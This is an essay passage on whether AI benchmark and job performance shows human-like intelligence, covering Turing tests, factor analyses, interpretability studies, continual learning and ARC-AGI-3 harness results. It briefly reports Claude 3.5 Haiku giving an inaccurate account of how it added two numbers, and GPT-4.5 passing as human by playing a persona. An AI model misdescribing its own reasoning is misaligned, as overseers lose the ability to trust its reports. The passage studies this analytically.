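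Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would not mean that machines could do whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. They predict that office workers, like programmers recently, would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking. If the gap is only a lag, agents would later take over the planning and checking too. The coding figures are an early test of this. If it is a lag, releases should start to catch up with activity as agents improve, even at firms that have not reorganised, whereas if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the firms that have reorganised should pull ahead.

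## Does doing the work show human-like thought?

If AI agents matched office workers at their jobs, it would still be an open question whether they think as people do. Some people argue that performance is evidence that they do. They reason that general intelligence produces good conversation, exam results and work in people, so it is probably also the cause when a machine produces the same things. Most of them have conversation and exams in mind, but the reasoning would apply equally to a machine that kept a firm's accounts.

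### The imitation game and its results

In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and has to decide which is the person. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. He treated success as enough to show intelligence but not as necessary, since a machine might think well and still imitate a person badly.

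Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with four programs and two separate groups of participants. Each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This result depended on a prompt that told the model to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 about 36% of the time. The model's abilities were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how it presented itself.

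Judges also chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in 23% of its games. The philosopher Ned Block describes how ELIZA works in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it finds the word "father" and replies with a stock question, such as what else comes to mind about him. Since a program this simple can fool judges that often, the result clearly depends a good deal on the judge.

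More time may help the judges. Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human* reports that in a version with 15-minute conversations, judges chose the newer GPT-5 as the human 59.3% of the time. Both the length and the model had changed, so the figure doesn't show which mattered. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models talked in mixed groups where everyone was also a judge, and people still sometimes took models for humans.

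Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finland, because models train on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They had the model write its own role instructions to keep their acting advice out of the experiment. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model passed, but passing meant only that the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve in a small study. The result is compatible with judges who would be right about twice as often as wrong in the long run.

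The judges' reasons are more informative than their verdicts. Judges who relied on style, such as slang or a missing comma, were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about known weaknesses of language models. In an earlier game among rock climbers, a model had mastered the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game tests whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. Passing takes real competence, but this is different from general intelligence, and a machine that passes with one group of judges may fail with another.

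### The evidence we accept from people

A broader form of the argument doesn't require the machine to deceive anyone. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* article, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They point out that we infer other people's understanding from how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and that we become more confident as the evidence builds up. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the available explanation that best accounts for what we observe. Chen and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to demand more of a machine than we demand of each other.

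Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the article, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the leading language models have reached the expert tier. They don't require the superhuman tier because hardly anyone reaches it. Hassabis's definition of AGI, which includes the creativity of the greatest scientists, would require it.

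Much of the article argues that things critics find missing in language models are inessential to intelligence:

- **A body.** The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.
- **Initiative.** An oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when somebody asked, would still count as intelligent.
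- **Freedom from invented facts.** People misremember things too, often with great confidence.
- **Human-like processing.** The brain is one design for a thinking system, and there may be others.

Chen and colleagues therefore claim that models have general intelligence of a rather alien kind, not that models think the way people do.

Philosophers have complained that the definition shifts during the argument. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story observes that if general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks people can do, then tasks that require moving around and handling things should count. An alien who communicated only by radio might be intelligent but would not meet that definition. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".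 Chen and colleagues could repair the argument by limiting it to tasks a person can do through text, much as METR limits its definition of AGI to non-physical work. The conclusion would then cover a large part of human cognition rather than almost all of it.

### Language as a way into other tasks

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig offer an explanation for why a program trained to predict words could be general. Earlier systems could do only the tasks their engineers had foreseen, but a language model can attempt any task that someone can describe to it. In their example, a user defines "equiantonyms" as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", and asks the model for some. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the prompt without any change to its parameters.

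Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim that leading models can competently do nearly any information task people can do, as long as someone can pose it in ordinary language and measure the result. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas now calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else. Agents strengthen his case, since a model that can write commands can use other software for tasks it does badly itself.

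In people, language does not have this role. Musser notes that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are different, because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated. If he is right, the feature that makes models general also makes them unlike people. His claim would then support the view that models can match the range of human abilities, but count against the view that they think the way people do.

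A more practical objection is that describing a task to a model is much easier than getting the model to do it. The clients in the Remote Labor Index described their projects in plain language, and agents still failed at most of the 3D models and animations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in his reply *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, dismissed the 2023 essay as moving the goalposts. His criticism was fair for the models of the time, which made simple arithmetic mistakes, as the essay admitted. But by 2025 GPT-5 had earned full marks in mathematics on the ten-ability test, the kind of progress Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected. Language lets a model attempt almost any task, but its competence has to be established separately for each kind.

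### Behaving well without thinking

Block's paper gives the best-known reason to doubt that behaviour is enough to show human-like thought. People can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep those replies consistent, the programmers might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

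The machine would answer anything the judge might ask as sensibly as Aunt Bertha would, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant because he copies each one's moves in his game against the other.

If Block is right, intelligence cannot be defined by behaviour alone. But Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, and the lookup table barely weakens that claim because nobody could build one. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only one string in 10¹⁰⁰ made a sensible conversation, the table would be far too long to store. A real machine that holds a good conversation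 must therefore be doing something other than looking up the whole conversation.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, thinks the size of the table doesn't matter. He argues that once we know an unintelligent system could behave well, it is an open question how compact such a system could be, and that language models prove it can be quite compact. His argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

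Maudlin's other objection is harder to answer. An inference to the best explanation should use all the evidence, and when we judge a person we also know that they have a human brain and are not cheating with a phone. He compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery, where a glance is enough but would not be if we knew that people had been making convincing imitations. To put numbers on his example, suppose that every real apple and nine out of ten wax apples look right at a glance. In a shop where one apple in a thousand is wax, an apple that looks right is real 99.9% of the time. In a workshop where half are wax, it is real only about 53% of the time, because wax is a serious rival explanation for how it looks.

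For language models, the rival explanation is that developers trained them on an enormous record of human writing, so some of what looks like thought may be a repetition of what other people thought. Maudlin's argument shows that a good conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person, but not that it is worthless. Researchers can also look for evidence in the model's internal workings.

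Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, goes further and argues that the comparison between people and models fails because we already know how models produce their behaviour, by statistical prediction of the next piece of text. He thinks this mechanism explains the behaviour without any need to add understanding. But "it predicts the next word" describes the task a model was trained on, not how it does the task, and these belong to different levels in Marr's terms. Predicting the last line of a proof might require something very like following the proof. Vannacci's standard would also be nearly impossible for any machine to meet, since its builders could always describe some mechanism that accounts for what it does.

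Block does not require a machine to process information as people do. He imagines Martians who share our conversation, our films and our scholarship but have quite different psychological mechanisms. He thinks calling them unintelligent for this reason would be "crude human chauvinism". The lookup table fails because its process is so poor that it does not learn and has no general principles for solving problems. On this point Block and Chen and colleagues agree, although readers often take them for opponents.

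### Practised tasks and flexible competence

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to the *Nature* article in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accept that the scores are high but deny that they show generality. They take general intelligence to mean coping with unfamiliar situations, uncertain information and changing aims. A benchmark isolates one narrow skill under controlled conditions, so even many good results may not add up to flexible competence.

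They also argue that developers increasingly train models on a benchmark's own questions or on artificial data that closely resembles them. In medical studies they cite, models still answered accurately when key inputs were missing, but became unreliable after minor changes to the questions. If a student can give the right diagnosis without looking at the X-ray, the question doesn't test whether she can read X-rays. This is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

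Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and say that such modest effects are hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But slow adoption and a few remaining bottlenecks could produce the same figure even if the machines were highly intelligent, so it is little evidence about cognition. Their complaint that models lack lasting goals of their own conflicts directly with the oracle example, and it will not persuade readers who think an oracle could be intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks the argument from the oracle example is much too hasty. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in response to new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have given no real argument against this.

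Agüera y Arcas and Norvig usefully divide such criticisms into empirical and prescriptive ones. An empirical critic thinks that a certain kind of machine will fail certain tests, and is refuted if it passes them. A prescriptive critic also requires the machine to be built in a certain way. They reply to the prescriptive critic that a good test should be enough, and that if it isn't, somebody should improve the test. Most of what Quattrociocchi and colleagues say about practised questions is empirical, so better tests can address it. Examiners can invent new tasks, withhold the X-ray to see what happens, and change details that shouldn't matter. If a model still did well on such tests, much of the criticism would be answered.

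### What one score predicts

We learn more about a person than about a machine from a test, even when neither has practised for it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede this, although it weakens their case. They write that when someone passes a law exam, we assume that she can also handle related questions and that she has the broad competence people generally have. By 2023, models had passed such exams without being qualified to practise law.

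Inferring a person's other abilities from one of them is reasonable because human abilities correlate. If two mental tests have a correlation of 0.6, people who score two standard deviations above the mean on one will score, on average, 1.2 (0.6 × 2) standard deviations above the mean on the other. A calculator does arithmetic perfectly but can't read, so researchers can't assume that these correlations hold for machines and have to measure them again across many models.

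Several groups have now done this, and nearly all the correlations they found are positive. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, with separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and basic text prediction. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a stronger general factor in models than in people. Omega hierarchical, roughly the share of variation in total scores that a single general factor accounts for, was 0.94 for the models and in the middle to high 0.80s for people. The researchers declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence because their tests were too alike and included no spatial ones.

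In recent studies of newer models, one factor also accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores. The share is 75% for 156 models on ten standard benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), 79.4% for a set of frontier models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), and 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). A model that beats another at mathematics will therefore probably beat it at science questions too, which supports Chen and colleagues against the objection that each score reflects an isolated trick.

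There are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of just 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge, although as few as five models may have had scores on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single number for each model predicts most of its scores well but does not capture everything. It cites an analysis that found a second pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

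A strong general factor could also arise because newer models tend to have more training data, more computing power and better methods, which improve many scores at once. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) tries to separate out the effect of size by modeling each capability as something that rises with the logarithm of a model's size, plus a remainder that size doesn't explain. If size and date account for most of the general factor, it describes the industry's progress more than how abilities are related within any one model.

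Factor analysis will also miss an ability that every model lacks, as may be the case with long-term memory storage, and it can miss one that nearly all people share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* attributes the strong factor partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. If so, high scores on ten such benchmarks are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, which weakens an argument that relies on accumulating evidence.

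The answer is even less clear for paid work. *One Capability or Many?* checked economic benchmarks in two ways, by how their scores relate to scores on other tests and by what they predict, and got conflicting results. GPT-5's results in 2025 show how badly a prediction can go wrong, since its GDPval score gave no indication that it would fail at nearly all the freelance projects.

### Looking at the process

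Researchers can also look inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable copy of parts of the model, in which each component responds to something a person can recognise, and traced which components led to the answer. They then checked some of their conclusions by strengthening or suppressing the corresponding activity in the original model.

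The model used parallel routes to add the numbers. One estimated that the total was somewhere near 92. Another worked out only that the total must end in 5, because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to do addition separately, by whatever method predicted the right answer.

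This finding is evidence that the model does more than look up whole sums it has seen. The component for adding 6 and 9 was also active in different kinds of text, such as a citation where the year of publication could be worked out from the journal's volume number. Reusing a piece of arithmetic in this way is a small general skill, which Block's table lacked. But the model does not follow the steps a child uses to add on paper, so on this evidence the two are at most weakly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense.

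The false explanation is weaker evidence against human-like thought than it may seem, because people also describe their own thinking badly. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and none mentioned its position. The false explanation does show that a model's account of its reasoning is poor evidence of the process it used, so a transcript that reads like human thought doesn't establish that the model thinks like a human. Evidence from inside models is also still limited. Anthropic's researchers reported that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

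Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe another comparison, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people became less confident or withheld judgement, while models tended to give confident ratings even if the material was marked as uncertain. Comparing only the final ratings would have missed this difference.

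*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, an ambitious attempt to reproduce human behaviour in detail. Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted the choices of people whose data was not used in training, and in almost every experiment it was more accurate than the specialised models psychologists had built. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, for instance from spaceships to magic carpets. The extra training made the model's internal activity better at predicting brain scans, although the training data included no scans.

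Matching people's mistakes as well as their successes is better evidence of a shared process than high scores are. But Centaur was trained to match both, which makes it rather like the calculator with built-in delays from the discussion of children's sums. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues gave it tasks in which human limits should show. People can recall a string of about seven digits, while Centaur recalled up to 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some experiments with an instruction to always give the same answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often continued to predict the choices that participants had made under the original instructions. It had probably learned, at least in part, statistical patterns in sequences of choices rather than how a person understands a task.

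Binz and colleagues can reply that an accurate predictor is valuable even if it works differently from a human mind. They used Centaur to find regularities in people's choices that a simpler theory had missed, and then improved the theory. This is a good use of Centaur, but it requires only that Centaur's output resemble people's choices.

### How far the argument can reach

Performance is direct evidence of equal results. If a model solves new problems as well as experts do, it is human-level at those problems, and neither the lookup table nor the facts about its training changes that. Showing equal range requires more evidence. Given the correlations, it is reasonable to expect a model that does well on several text-based tests to do well on another. But they give little support for extending this to memory, vision or a month-long project, each of which needs its own tests.

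Whether equal performance shows an equal ability to learn depends on what the tests record. Critics point out that children learn words and concepts from far fewer examples than models need. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed only one. The two masters do play equally well, but on Chollet's measure the faster learner is more intelligent, so the reply works only if we ignore learning efficiency. In-context learning is better evidence, since a model that plays a new card game well after a few hands has learned it from little experience. But its prior knowledge is hard to measure, and the learning doesn't last.

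Finished work is almost no evidence that an AI did it the way a person would. A correct set of accounts looks the same whether the bookkeeper carried digits in her head, used a calculator or worked out each total by two parallel routes. Response times, characteristic mistakes and expressions of doubt can narrow down the method, but an employer who receives the accounts sees none of these.

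## Does automating most work require human-like thought?

A machine can do a task without copying the mental steps a person uses, as calculators did when they took over clerks' arithmetic. Sceptics often argue that machines cannot do most jobs because they do not learn or understand as people do, but this argument fails if "as people do" means by the same mental steps. In a more serious version, sceptics argue that machines cannot do most jobs without continual learning, meaning that they must keep getting better at the work, as a new employee does, whatever their internal process.

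### What an employee learns in six months

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of the argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argues that jobs involve unforeseen situations and unwritten knowledge, which people handle by learning as they work. Language models don't learn this way because their parameters stay fixed after training, so he expects most jobs to remain out of their reach until this changes.

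Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post online and help him write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these short, self-contained, text-only tasks, but it troubled him more that they did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what interests his audience. A model sometimes picked up his taste mid-session, after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but lost it by the next session.

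Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told Patel that, even without further AI progress, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel disagreed, guessing that if progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone.

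In a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked why employers value people. He argues that the lab prepares its slides in its own way, and that next week the biologist will have another small task specific to the lab. Building a training process for each task would never be worth it, whereas a person can learn each one from a brief explanation and some practice.

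Patel also rejects the explanation that firms are merely slow to adopt AI. He borrows the researcher Steven Byrnes's comparison with skilled immigrants, who fit into an economy almost at once. If models were really like people on a server, Patel argues, firms would adopt them faster than they hire people, because a model could read all of a company's messages in minutes. The comparison works best for unregulated office work. A surgeon who moves to another country may wait years for a licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of delay for AI.

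Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, although Dario Amodei of Anthropic has been more hopeful. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed give a more general reason why systems need to keep learning in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They think the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that whatever a system learns beforehand will be only approximate, and it will have to keep correcting itself. They have a commercial interest in being right, since they founded a company to build agents that do this.

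Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave Patel a longer list of missing abilities in *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). He thought of an agent as something like an employee or an intern, and said the agents of the time didn't work by that standard. They weren't intelligent enough, were weak outside text, couldn't use a computer properly, and didn't remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about a decade to fix, based on intuition from some 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

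Karpathy's own work changed much sooner than that. By March 2026 he had not written a line of code in months, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026). He joined Anthropic in May, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* describes a post from that October in which he wrote that advanced AI had cut some of the most expert technical work from years to weeks, but that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift". Agents thus took over much of the work in programming without continual learning. They have not done so in most occupations, and one possible reason is that they cannot learn on the job.

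Yann LeCun's position, often cited on the same side, is about cognition rather than jobs. In a lecture at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He prefers "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in an internal representation of their surroundings instead of predicting the next word. His claim supports a conclusion about jobs only if most jobs need human-like intelligence, which LeCun denies in a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They hold that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general. LeCun can therefore expect, without contradiction, that language models will fall short of human intelligence and that specialised machines will do a great deal of human work.

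### Chess, translation and specialised services

Experts have been wrong before about which tasks need human-like thought. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess in 2017 by playing about 44 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 219,000, roughly a 200th as many. AlphaZero was not very intelligent on Chollet's definition, which measures how little experience a learner needs, but it still surpassed human players because it could play practice games very quickly.

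Translation seemed a harder case. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was a sentence about a child who finds his toy box: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need something like an encyclopaedia to know this, and that nobody could supply one. Today's systems usually translate such sentences correctly. Translation does take knowledge of the world, as he argued, but he was wrong about how a machine could get it, since these systems learned from enormous quantities of text.

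Chess and translation don't show whether other work can be automated without human-like thought. A chess program can generate its own practice games, and translation systems had millions of sentences that people had already translated. A new account manager has no comparable supply of examples of what a particular client dislikes.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed covering all tasks without a human-like agent, through what he called comprehensive AI services. Each service does a limited task, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit, and some services develop and test new ones. When a new kind of task comes up, the development services build a system for it on request. Together, the services could do everything people do, though no single service would have a person's range of abilities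 or pursue long-term aims of its own.

Drexler's main insight is that the system that performs a task need not be the one that learned it. An employee both learns a procedure and performs it, but with software, one process can do all the learning and produce a finished system that does the work. The learning process can also use the experience of every copy of that system. If cars report each near miss to a central system, it will learn more about a rare hazard than any one driver could.

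Drexler could therefore answer the macrophage example by saying that a development service would build a classifier for that laboratory's slides, and another for next week's task. Patel objects to this because of its cost, so his objection weakens as machines take over the building. But the more cheaply and quickly the development services could learn any new task, the more the whole collection would resemble the continual learner that Patel thinks is necessary. Drexler makes a good case that most work does not require a single agent with a human-like mind, but his proposal still needs some part of the system to learn new tasks as they come up.

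Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems should outperform general ones. Any system has limited capacity, so it can usually improve more at a narrow task if it doesn't also have to cover unrelated ones. They compare this to biology, where a generalist organism never has the ideal combination of traits for any one environment. Language models fit this argument poorly, because one general model has replaced many programs built for single language tasks. The argument may apply better to finished products than to the models companies build them from.

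### Training for one job at a time

AI companies already do something like what Drexler described, though mostly with one general model. Patel describes a supply chain of firms that build training environments, which are simulated workplaces with a way to grade the model's work. One environment might teach a model to navigate a web browser, and another to build financial models in Excel. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on experts, including physicians and PhDs, who write questions and example answers.

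The ARC Prize Foundation, a research organisation that Chollet co-founded, writes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that present models can automate work in any field where the underlying model has enough knowledge and its answers can be checked exactly. The foundation finds it strange that machine reasoning depends so heavily on knowledge of the field, since human reasoning does not. It is the organisation most closely associated with defining intelligence as efficient learning, yet it expects agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy without such learning, as companies pay for the necessary data and checks in one field after another.

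Dubach writes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy also uses the need for exact checks to explain why models can be superb at code and mathematics but still give foolish advice about whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away.

Whether job-by-job training can cover most work depends largely on how many workplaces share each skill. Suppose a training environment costs $200,000 to build and saves $2,000 for each workplace that uses the skill. The environment pays for itself if 100 workplaces use the skill. Far more than 100 workplaces build financial models in Excel. But only one laboratory needs to recognise macrophages on its own slides, so nobody would build an environment for that skill unless the cost fell below $2,000.

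Patel argues that if the companies' models were about to learn on the job, all this preparation would be a waste of money, and if they were not, AGI is not close. He accepts that it is more efficient to teach a model once to use browsers and other common tools than to have every copy learn separately, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on its company and context. His inference from the companies' spending is weaker, because a company that thought continual learning was three years away could still profit from selling models that can use Excel until then.

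Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied under the June essay, disagrees that reinforcement learning must be unlike human learning. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. A model could do the same, but it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree, and both have been shrinking. He also suspects that ordinary extra training would have solved Patel's problem with transcripts, but that nobody had yet made this easy for customers to do.

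Greenblatt also points out that in 2025, agents could not match what a human software engineer did in three hours, a period too short for learning on the job to matter much. Something else was holding the agents back, such as poor judgement or getting confused. If so, continual learning alone would not have been enough to automate the job, and other improvements could still automate a good deal of it.

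### Notes in place of memory

An employee who forgot everything overnight could still be useful if she kept good notes. AI agents similarly rely on notes between sessions, and better notes may make lasting changes to the model unnecessary for most jobs.

A model uses the text in front of it, called its context, far more precisely than what it learned in training. Patel gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version stores about 0.07 bits for each token (a word or part of a word) it trained on and about 320 kilobytes, 35 million times as much, for each token in its context. Karpathy compares trained knowledge to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory.

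At that rate, an assistant that dealt with 20,000 words a day would need about two terabytes of memory to keep a working year in its context. Some newer models store less for each token, but developers still have to save memory. One method, retrieval, searches stored files and puts only the relevant ones into the context. Another, compaction, has the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary.

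Summaries can leave out important information. Patel found that a coding agent would often undo an improvement that had taken real effort, because the reason for it was missing from the summary. Retrieval can also bring up irrelevant information. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an August 2026 essay, gives the example of an assistant that answers a question about fruit flies and then explains how the answer bears on the user's job search. According to the essay, everything agents learned from their users at that time was still stored in text files that the harness fed back to them.

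Notes are best for recording facts a person could write down, such as where the invoices are or which client dislikes phone calls, and much worse for recording a skill like playing the saxophone. Most office work lies between the two. Patel could not state everything his editors had learned, but a store of their past edits might convey much of it by example. In his experience, models improved within a session once they were given a few of his rewritten paragraphs, which suggests this could work.

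Developers could also retrain the model on its recent work every week or every night. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects this to be clumsy at first and gradually become continual learning. The main technical obstacle is that new training can overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed consider it "totally curable" with a learning method of their own.

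The best test of all this would be to follow a deployed agent in one job for six months and measure whether it improved as much as a new employee. Published evidence of this kind is scarce. Most of what is available is users' impressions or experiments that last hours, and the best of these experiments use a set of video games.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

*ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 small games that test how efficiently a player learns something unfamiliar. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or what counts as winning, so the player has to experiment. Like Chollet's earlier grid puzzles, the games require only basic ideas, such as objects, shapes and gravity. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation has published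 25 games and keeps the other 110, which are harder, for testing.

The score depends on the number of actions. For each level that the machine completes, it is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the machine took and h is the number a typical successful person took. Machines get a little extra credit for beating the human number, but only up to a limit. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking between actions is free.

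Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, totaling 15. A machine that matched the human number of actions on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10%.

The foundation claims that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. This was its condition for accepting a game. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

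Scores have risen very quickly, although under different conditions:

| Date (2026) | System | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Private | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Private | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Private | 30.16% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own settings | Public | 38.3% |
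| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Private | 99.9% |

The 0.50% was the best score at the test's release. The rise from there to 62.7% is the fairest measure of progress, because every company's models used the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the more popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of a better model with that of a different harness. By late November, OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra 6.2, according to TheZvi's *AI #196*.

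The harnesses differ mostly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction. The score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

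OpenAI was testing its own product on the easier games, but the foundation later found the same pattern in its own tests on private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that in the standard harness the model chooses which notes to carry forward, while the Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. With the adapter, and with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, far above its best result on the standard harness. This is strong evidence that substitutes for memory can work very well over the length of a game.

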